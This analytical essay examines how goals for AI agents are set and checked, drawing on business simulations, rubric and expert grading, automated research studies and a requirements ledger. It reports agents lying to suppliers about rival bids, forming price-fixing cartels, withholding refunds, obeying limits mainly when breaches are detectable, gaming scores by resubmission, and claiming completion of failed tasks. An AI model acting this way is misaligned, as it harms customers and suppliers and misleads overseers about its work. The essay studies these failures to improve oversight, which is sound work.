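Opus 5's predecessors had behaved similarly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided refunds and coordinated prices. A slide from Andon Labs' talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference shows the model weighing an unkept promise of $3.50 to a customer against the thought that "every dollar counts". In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described how Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon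 Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the earlier models' deception, apart from some price-fixing, and scored much worse than Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that dishonesty wins, because Opus 4.8 also made choices that honesty didn't require. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged far more for a Coke than its competitors.

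Other results point the opposite way. Fable 5 schemed more than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and finished behind both in the Arena. dataqbs (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won an earlier contest with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers. If Sol's $655 in refunds also covers six runs, it paid customers about $109 a run that it owed them, only 1.5 per cent of its final balance in July. The number of runs is small, but there is no sign that an agent has to cheat to do well. However, an owner cannot tell from the balance whether an agent cheated.

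### How far the instruction invited it

TechRepublic summarizes the agents' mission in the Arena as making more money than the other models. A human manager given that instruction would assume the law still applied, and would probably expect to be fired for defrauding customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped AI systems would learn to supply these implied terms.

The simulation made misconduct profitable and free of risk. Agents could report it to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. Andon Labs' conference slide lists its design principles as making the setting realistic, creating incentives and not forcing the model into any behaviour. That seems a fair description, because the agents still had to choose misconduct and some didn't. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, and the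 older Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because, in its words, "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

The other models also understood what they were doing. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors.

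Fable 5's remark also shows that it suspected, at least sometimes, that the business wasn't real. On another occasion it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs says Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, considers it unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

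If the models cheat only because they think nobody can get hurt, the results are weaker evidence of how they would run real businesses. But an agent like that could still cheat real customers if it mistook them for simulated ones, and a company's order system may look a lot like a test. Project Vend can't settle whether these models would cheat in a real business, because its published phases used Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and Andon Labs dates the trend towards deception from Opus 4.6. A useful experiment would put a model that cheated in the simulation in charge of a real shop, with close monitoring, and compare its conduct in the two settings.

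### Five hundred days as chief executive

Running a vending machine involves fairly few decisions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026, revised July 2026) puts the agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash on hand at the end, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero.

Each simulated week, the agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. The business earns money from subscriptions and from advertising inside the product. Nearly everything that makes the product attractive costs money, often weeks before it brings in revenue. The simulated customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer subscribes only if the product's quality is high enough for the price. The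 agent can't see these thresholds or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and social media posts. Competitors also improve, customers' tastes change, and the economy rises and falls.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run.

| Manager | Bankruptcies | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
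| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| A program with fixed rules | Not given | $15.76 million |

Ranked by each model's best run, Qwen comes first and Sol second. Four models went bankrupt in every run. Ranking by the best run favors erratic models, but an owner who hires an agent gets only one run. Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, and counting them as zero brings its average down to $3.8 million.

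The program that beat every model doesn't use a language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator. The models didn't have that advantage, so the program's lead over Fable 5 isn't very informative. But it shows that steady, simple management can make money in this simulated market, which most of the models failed to do.

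The leading models' runs show how a closing date leaves later value out of the score. Sol built a large customer base early but had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8's customer count also fell to zero partway through. On day 501, both companies would have had cash but no customers. The agent's task was to maximise cash, so this isn't cheating, but few founders would call it success. Fable 5 kept its customers to the end. However, on day 469 it forecast that weekly operations spending, which pays for customer support among other things, would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 over the following weeks. Poor support at that stage drives away customers, but most of their payments would have come too late to count.

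Chen and colleagues argue that most tests of agents involve a clear goal, a short task and quick feedback. Such tests don't show whether an agent can act sensibly through long periods of uncertainty, extract information from noisy data, adapt when the world changes, and coordinate many decisions toward one goal. In CEO-Bench, models that could operate every tool still managed their companies so badly that the companies failed.

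When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance. The researchers take this as evidence that models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a near goal. But a new company may not earn back its spending within 50 days, in which case an agent that hardly traded would score highest.

CEO-Bench's simulator follows explicit rules almost throughout, whereas in Vending-Bench a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues warn that this model can reward unrealistic promises, so lying to suppliers may be more profitable there than in real trade. But CEO-Bench leaves out legal compliance and security, so a high score is no evidence that a model would run a company lawfully.

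### Ways to close the objective

An owner can make such an objective checkable by dividing the business into shorter tasks, setting a profit target under fixed constraints, or reviewing the agent's work periodically. None of these studies compared the three approaches directly, but each contains some relevant evidence.

The price check in Project Vend is the best evidence for shorter tasks. It worked because the task ended when the agent knew the cost and delivery date, rather than when it had made a certain profit. Measuring profit over a shorter period would make things worse. In the refund example, an agent judged on this week's profit would lose $3.50 by paying the refund but expect to lose only about $0.33 by refusing, so it would never pay. A task that ends in "refunded", "refused with a reason" or "escalated" avoids this if someone checks the refusals.

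The owner gives up whatever the tasks leave out. A list of tasks for restocking and refunds wouldn't have covered the $100 offer for soft drinks, and handling a single sale doesn't involve deciding whether a snack shop should stock tungsten. CEO-Bench also illustrates this risk, because a company can go under even when each of its routine tasks is completed correctly.

A profit target under constraints leaves the agent more freedom. The owner might ask for $500 a month, with no false claims to suppliers, no agreements with competitors on price, and every valid refund paid within a week. A fixed target has the advantages and gaps of satisficing, so the owner has to rely mainly on the constraints to prevent bad behaviour. TechRepublic recommends limits of this kind and cites a benchmark on coercive AI managers, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour across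 the models tested. But the models in AccountingBench eventually ignored instructions not to invent transactions.

An agent may be more likely to obey a constraint when a breach is easy to detect. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on the risk of detection than on the harm, but cautions that this comes from a single evaluation. An owner can enforce a rule on refunds by checking the payment records, but enforcing a rule against invented bids requires finding out whether a rival supplier really made the offer. Where possible, the owner should build the limit into the software, as Anthropic did by giving Claudius no way to pay for purchases without a person.

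Constraints also cost money when they don't fit the market. Seymour Cash set a rule of "No pricing under 50% margin", which would require a drink that costs $1.50 to sell for at least $3.00. Rivals in the Arena were charging about $2.15, so the shop would have sold very few. A list of constraints also covers only what its author thought of, so it would probably leave out something like a 1958 law on onions.

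Periodic review can catch such surprises. Anthropic's employees stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage, though only because they happened to see the messages. Review also needs consequences. Opus 5 ignored refunds in a simulation where nobody acted on complaints. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so more to avoid penalties than on ethical grounds. An agent like that would probably behave better under a reviewer who can penalise it, at least in whatever the reviewer examines. The reviewer shouldn't be another copy of the same model, given how often Cash said yes.

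Every week in CEO-Bench, each agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. An owner reviewing an agent's business can ask for the same forecast and treat a large error as a reason to look more closely while there is still money left.

Reviews take up the owner's time and happen only after the agent has acted. A supplier who lowered a price because of an invented bid has already lost the money by the end of the month. More frequent reviews limit the damage but leave less of the work to the agent. An owner who checks only the bank balance also repeats the original mistake. On day 420, Sol's owner would have seen a healthy balance and would have learned that there were no customers only by looking up the number. The reviewer should therefore also check unpaid refunds,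 remaining stock and a sample of the agent's messages to suppliers and competitors.

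## Research and professional work: rubrics, claim lists and expert judgement

No number measures a market analysis, a legal opinion or a research paper the way a bank balance measures a business, and the writer can always revise the work again. People who give such work to agents have tried three substitutes: grading the result against a list of criteria, asking experts to compare it with a professional's work, and requiring a standard of evidence instead of a particular result.

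### Scoring a report item by item

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a person or a judging model grades a piece of work. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a supplier offers a 2 per cent discount on every invoice that the company pays within 10 days instead of 60. The finance manager asks an agent whether to accept, and grades its report:

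| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives last year's total purchases from the supplier | 15 | Yes |
| Calculates the yearly discount correctly | 20 | Yes |
| Describes the terms of the offer | 15 | Yes |
| Cites a document for every figure | 15 | Yes |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 15 | Yes |
| Checks that the company has enough cash to pay early | 20 | No |

The report scores 80 per cent and recommends accepting the offer. But if the company accepted, it would run out of cash in March and miss its payroll, so the report is worse than useless. A two-line note that warned of the shortage, cited the cash forecast and advised against the offer would score only 50 per cent.

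Giving the cash criterion more weight doesn't help much, because the weight would have to exceed 80 before the bad report scored below half. Making the criterion compulsory is simpler, since any report that fails it then fails overall. But the manager would have to know in advance that cash is the critical issue, and a manager who already knows that has little need for the report.

The same thing happens with rubrics written by experienced accountants. In one task from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark that few models can pass consistently, a model has to review a law firm's records of costs paid on behalf of clients. The main error is that the firm recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an expense instead of an asset. Benchek and colleagues describe an attempt by Muse Spark 1.1, which found the relevant bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the money, and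 concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. This answer met 11 of 24 criteria, or 46 per cent, although anyone who followed it would have left the error in the books.

The criteria in APEX-Accounting have no weights, so identifying the misrecorded fees counts as much as reporting that an account balance is zero. Each criterion must also make sense on its own. This makes grading more reliable, but no criterion can withhold credit for a correct subtotal when the conclusion is wrong.

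The judging model grades individual criteria well. It agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 97.1 per cent of 1,687 criteria. But it rejected 2.6 per cent of the criteria that the experts considered met, and such errors add up when a task has many criteria. If they were independent, a flawless answer to a task with 14 criteria would get full marks only about 70 per cent of the time. The errors probably concentrate on a few ambiguous criteria, but a company that requires full marks should still have a person check answers that fall just short.

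Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes the current version of the benchmark, which has 100 tasks and 1,475 criteria. The top score is 71.5 per cent of criteria, compared with 56.4 per cent on the 160 tasks of the July version. Because the tasks changed, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is progress. According to Mercor, the best models meet most of the criteria but fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Partial credit is useful for ranking models, but the share of fully completed tasks matters more for deciding whether to accept a month's accounts.

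The July version also left out any task that required a person's involvement, so models get no credit under its rubrics for asking a clarifying question. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that staff accountants have to ask such questions constantly. A manager therefore can't use the score to judge whether an agent escalates well.

### Rubrics built from real office work

*Finch* (2025) takes its tasks from the emails and spreadsheet histories of real companies, mainly Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its 172 workflows combine steps such as entering data, searching across files, building a financial model and writing a report. Experts spent over 700 hours annotating them, because a spreadsheet's history shows what an employee did next, which was not always the right thing to do.

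*Finch* reports that GPT-5.1 Pro passed 38.4 per cent of the workflows and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0 per cent. Both people and a calibrated judging model graded the results. The two AI agents' models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. A pass applies to a whole workflow, which is closer to what an employer needs than a percentage of criteria met.

*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for corporate finance, shows how the available evidence limits what a rubric can score. It scores accuracy only on questions about customer balances, invoices and payments, where the company's own records hold the answer. Answers to other questions can differ between sources. A price-to-earnings ratio, for example, depends on whether the source uses past or forecast earnings. For these questions, the benchmark mainly checks whether the agent's sources support its claims, so an answer that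 accurately repeats a bad source can pass.

The benchmark's designers also removed criteria that the models they tried already met. That makes sense for comparing models, because a criterion that every model meets can't separate good ones from bad ones. But a manager shouldn't use the shortened list as an exit criterion. If every model currently gets the customer's name right, checking the name doesn't help rank them, but a report with the wrong name is still unacceptable.

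### Asking experts which result they prefer

An expert who compares two finished pieces of work can consider qualities that nobody listed in advance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used this method. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled results from models and from a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which result came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

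Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original study, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with human professionals. In updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74 per cent.

The experts often disagreed with each other. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then the average of

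1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between the experts was 70.8 per cent. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56 per cent, so the experts shared a standard but applied it quite differently. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 came close to the human figure, with 65.7 per cent agreement with the experts. It did worse on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

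An expert's preference also doesn't show whether the work is usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 per cent of these losing results as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 per cent, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred the model's version. A company that needs a usable draft might accept many of the losing results but can't tolerate the catastrophic ones, and the win rate counts both as losses.

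Expert judgement is expensive as well. Suppose a professional lets a model try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for the review, H the time the professional would need alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For their tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 needed under five minutes, about one-ninetieth of the human time. With w at 39 per cent, the expected total is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11 per cent. Below a w of about 28 per cent, using the model wastes time. If the review took as long for a model whose work was good enough 74 per cent of the time, the professional would save a little under half.

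The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes, and it does not include the cost of a catastrophic error. GDPval's tasks are also unusually well specified. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Whether scores and preferences rise together

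A developer can also train a model against a rubric by rewarding it for each criterion its answers meet. The rubric is then subject to Goodhart's law, because the model may learn to raise its score without doing better work. One obvious way is to give several different answers so that one of them might satisfy the judge, which Mercor's judge penalises. Training could also find less visible tricks. To tell whether the rubric is a good proxy, the developer can check whether experts come to prefer the model's work as its score rises. If they don't, the model has only learned to satisfy the rubric.

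GDPval includes a mild version of this test, using a prompt instead of training. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long checklist that told it, among other things, to turn each document into images and inspect them for errors. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had affected over half of its PDF files, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent. Experts also preferred its work more often, but only by 5 percentage points, a fairly small gain given how common the black squares had been.

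Other measures have ranked the same models in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31 per cent of attempts in a test on professional documents, compared with 27 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored about 45 points lower on the firm's adaptation of GDPval, which uses Elo, a chess rating system that ranks players by whom they beat. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra would win about 44 per cent of comparisons with Sol. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45, so its work may have been less thorough.

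OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's judgement in professional work unmatched. It reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 18.1 for Sol, and lists no GDPval result. The tests use different tasks, and the adaptation doesn't use OpenAI's expert graders, so the drop is weak evidence about what professionals would prefer. Still, a buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily choose the wrong model.

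Neither example shows what happens when a model trains against a rubric for a long time. A developer who trains a model this way should keep some criteria out of the training and have experts compare the model's work from before and after. If scores rise on the training criteria but not on the others, and the experts don't prefer the later work, further training on that rubric is probably pointless.

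### A standard of evidence in place of a result

For some research, the person setting the goal can't know which result is achievable. OpenAI's guide to goals in Codex gives the example of reproducing *Deep Hedging*, a paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. Hedging means making trades that offset the risk of an existing position. The paper is about whether neural networks can learn to do this well, including when each trade has a cost.

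The guide rejects the goal "reproduce the paper" because it doesn't specify which results matter or what counts as reproducing them. The better version asks for the strongest reproduction that the available materials allow. Codex must attempt every headline result, verify the outputs, and end with a report that separates what it reproduced, what it only approximated, what was blocked and what remains uncertain. This version uses most of the six-part template for goals, but the outcome here is an honest account of the evidence.

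Codex listed the paper's claims, matched each one to the available evidence, and rebuilt what it could:

| Status | Work on *Deep Hedging* |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | The rules for pricing and hedging, a reference price from a standard market model, and the rate at which trading costs affect the price in another |
| Approximate | Newly trained hedging strategies whose results came close to the paper's |
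| Blocked | An exact repeat of the original training, because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds, the simulated market data or the saved networks |
| Uncertain | Whatever depends on that missing material |

The guide's sample entry records uncertainty separately from status. The claim that the learned strategy comes close to the ideal hedge when trading is free has the status "close approximate reproduction". The entry lists price checks and charts as evidence, and the missing training data as the remaining uncertainty. A reader can therefore see that the claim held up and why the match isn't exact.

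This improves on a single verdict. "Blocked" serves the same purpose as "impossible" for an invoice, and it comes with a reason that someone can check by looking for the file.

The standard still leaves important decisions to the agent. The goal doesn't define "close", so Codex could apply it to a price that differs by 1 per cent or by 10. Codex also drew up the list of claims, and a claim missing from the list can't receive a bad status. An agent could even make feeble attempts, mark everything as blocked and still comply with the wording. To prevent this, the person setting the goal could list the headline claims, set a tolerance for each, and ask someone else to rerun a few of the calculations.

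The example is also OpenAI's own demonstration of its product. The guide doesn't mention an independent expert checking the labels, and one successful case doesn't show how often Codex would label claims correctly. Reproducing a paper is also easier to judge than original research, because the paper supplies the claims and the agent doesn't have to decide which ones are worth testing.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

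Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on that harder problem, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. An agent had to write its own paper answering each question, and the original authors graded it as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

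There is good reason to avoid using ordinary peer review to test AI systems. When NeurIPS once had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Someone testing an AI system could also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it started with. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 for its running costs, separate credit for experiments, and full access to the web. It could send drafts to other AI systems for review.

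The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the first, called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Both found the writing impenetrable and the choice of data poorly justified. They liked the literature reviews, though, and thought the initial ideas resembled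 their own early approaches.

The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do after those first ideas. In the personas run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dismissed their most ambitious ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas would work. They then spent days refining a weaker paper, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

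Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the check, and the agents dropped claims that their experiments didn't support. So a paper can satisfy a strict standard of evidence and still contribute very little.

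The choice of end states may have contributed to this, because the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it hadn't found an answer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this may have led the agent to write a paper of negative results. Letting it stop and describe its failed attempts might have produced something more useful, although it wouldn't have answered the question.

The AI reviewers' verdicts are weak evidence that they can tell good papers from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents also had access to a more lenient external reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

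### How far two cases go

To test whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a persistent goal. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software passed it a new AI review and restarted it. This kept the agent working but did not improve its judgement about what to work on. It found a real dataset for its experiments, an improvement on the artificial changes that the first agent had mostly relied on, but the experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for writing.

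Two questions make a very small sample, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. A different model made the same mistakes, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but that run reused one of the questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra and didn't include Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.

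These limits matter less for judging the two papers than for drawing conclusions about other research. The papers scored far below the threshold for acceptance, and the agents broke simple rules such as the page limit. But an agent might do much better on a question that needs less creativity, or one that experiments can answer clearly and quickly.

### Research with a score to climb

Such questions exist in AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, Chen partly through its fellows programme, and Wen is at UC Berkeley. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the two rejected papers.

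Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. Separate software then scored the result on three to five public tests. For each test, the software calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. A geometric mean would also have given zero to the discount report that ignored the company's cash.

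The agents never saw the questions in these tests, and Chen and colleagues kept one more test for each behaviour entirely secret. On all ten secret tests, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. This suggests that it is harder to satisfy several different measures with a trick than to satisfy one, which is also relevant to training a model against a rubric.

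For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck in the scoring.

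A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. The tests are also proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the methods might harm abilities that nobody measured.

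Measurable feedback probably helped a great deal, though it may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, which both used Opus 4.8. An agent with a reliable score every half hour can discard a bad idea quickly, and it doesn't need to know in advance which ideas are promising. On one behaviour, 98 per cent of the methods were variations on a single approach from the literature, and the scores still rose. The agents writing papers got feedback too, but it came as a list of objections, and they had to judge which ones were fatal.

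However, the studies also differ in the number of agents, the number of attempts and the standard of success. Reducing a known fault in a small model is a lower standard than writing a paper for a leading conference. The contrast therefore supports only the conclusion that a capable agent can do useful research when people have already chosen good measures and protected them from tampering. It doesn't show that agents will remain bad at choosing research questions. A better test would give the same agents one research problem twice, once with a score and once without, and have the same experts judge both results.

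Until such evidence exists, Christiano's worry that measurable goals will crowd out other goals applies to research too, because agents make scored questions much easier to pursue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Africa and Nguyen could explain what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had worked on the same questions for months, but a company or laboratory will have no such reviewer for a question that nobody has studied.

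## Linking each result to the goal it serves so that people can judge it

Unlike Africa and Nguyen, most people who receive an agent's work haven't studied the same question for months, so they need a quicker way to find out what the agent did and why. One way is to record the goal so that a reader can trace each action and result back to the requirement it serves and to whoever set it.

### What a traceable goal records

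The idea comes from software engineering. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) defined traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards to the parts of the system that fulfil it and backwards to its origin. They studied the subject for a year with more than 100 practitioners, using focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation.

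They divided a requirement's life into the periods before and after it enters the written specification. Existing tools mostly tracked the second period, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the first. The most common complaint was that practitioners couldn't find or reach the people behind a requirement. Listing contributors in a document didn't solve this, partly because responsibilities kept changing. Even with good documents, practitioners often needed to talk to those people, because something was always missing or out of date.

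For an agent's work, a traceable record needs six entries per requirement. In the case of the 100 chairs, of which only 90 arrived, one set might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Pay only for goods that arrived |
| Source | Payment procedure, section 3, version of 1 March |
| Owner | The finance manager |
| Actions | Compared invoice 4471 with the receipt of 2 May, then searched for later deliveries up to 9 May |
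| Evidence | The invoice bills 100 chairs and the receipt records 90 |
| Status | Not met, escalated to the finance manager |

A log of the same work might read "opened invoice, opened receipt, searched deliveries, sent message". Every line is true, but the reader has to guess the purpose of each action. The reader may also not notice if the agent never checked whether the company had already paid for the chairs, because the log would have no line about it. A record arranged by requirement would make this omission visible, because the row for "do not pay twice" would have no evidence in it.

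Gotel and Finkelstein found that recording this information took people a lot of work and brought them little benefit. Agents ease that problem because software can record actions and evidence automatically, but people still have to identify the source and the owner.

### Requirements that agents read but did not meet

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured how often agents miss requirements in their instructions. They used SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which an agent uses tools to produce files, guided by written instructions for that kind of work. They extracted 509 requirements from the material the agents could see. Seven models satisfied between 79.6 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 86.4 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) of them. A task has about six requirements on average, so a model that satisfies 86 per cent of all requirements can still fail many tasks.

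The agents' completion claims exceeded the official pass rates by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the smallest gap, passed 62 tasks and claimed to have completed the 25 it failed. Li and colleagues say that every valid run ended in a completion claim, which would make the gap equal to the failure rate. That fits the figures for three models. For the other four, the gap is 7 to 14 points smaller than the failure rate, so either some runs ended without a claim or the figures contain an error. Because the agents claimed completion after nearly every run, a claim is very weak evidence that a particular run succeeded.

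### From a proposal to an accepted result

The proposed remedy is software called SpecHarness. The agent still plans and does the work, but it can only propose that a requirement has been met. SpecHarness determines what goes into the official record, called the ledger.

One task asks for a web page that displays data using D3, a charting library. The page must be in a particular folder and work offline with a local copy of the library. SpecHarness handles such a task in five steps.

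Before the agent starts, a language model turns the requirements in the task and instructions into obligations, each linked to the passage it came from. The model has no access to the hidden tests later used to determine whether the task passed. An obligation becomes mandatory only if the text is specific enough, trusted software can observe the relevant fact, and a reliable validator exists. A validator is a small program that returns "passed", "failed" or "error". Li and colleagues built 278 validators for SkillsBench and tested them on correct work, deliberate violations, missing inputs and broken tools. They kept the 250 that behaved as expected every time.

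The agent proposes to write the files. SpecHarness can enforce 110 of the 250 mandatory obligations by blocking a forbidden action before it happens. For the other 140, it lets the agent act in an isolated environment and then checks the effect.

Trusted software then checks the files themselves. Evidence counts only if it comes from the authorised source and the validator returns "passed" or "failed". The agent's statement that the page works doesn't count, and neither does a tool's success message. If the validator crashes, the status doesn't change.

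SpecHarness **commits** each result by writing it to the ledger with the versions of the files it examined. It also commits failures and tells the agent which requirement failed so that the agent can attempt a repair. If the agent later edits the page, the earlier "passed" result becomes stale and the validator has to run again. In a test with 248 deliberate changes, SpecHarness withdrew all 595 affected results. With the staleness rule switched off, outdated evidence remained usable in all 248 cases.

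**Finalization.** The agent can ask to finish, but the request succeeds only under this condition:

finish → for every mandatory obligation o: committed(o) ∧ satisfied(o) ∧ fresh(o)

The task stays open if any obligation is missing, failed or stale. Claude Code also uses a separate judge instead of the working model to decide whether the task is done. But that judge reads only the conversation, whereas these validators examine the files.

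### What the ledger changed, and its price

Li and colleagues compared agents with and without SpecHarness on SkillsBench and on GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions that must follow written guidelines. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Measure | SkillsBench, without → with | GuideBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 61.1% → 73.1% | 86.2% → 91.3% |
| Requirements not satisfied | 17.4% → 9.3% | 10.4% → 5.0% |
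| Runs accepted as complete that fail the official test | 32.8% → 12.8% | 13.8% → 6.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 74 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with SpecHarness, compared with 62 without it. Of the 13 tasks the model failed, SpecHarness accepted six as complete and kept the other seven open. Those seven are much less dangerous for someone receiving the work than failures that the agent reports as finished.

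The comparison favours SpecHarness because its agents got feedback from the validators and could repair their work, while the others got none. An experiment that removed parts of the system gives some idea of what the ledger itself contributes. Without the commit rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell only from 85.1 to 81.6 per cent, but wrongly accepted runs rose from 6.9 to 25.3 per cent. The rule seems to matter mostly for stopping failed work from being accepted, although Li and colleagues caution that the variants didn't use the same amount of computing.

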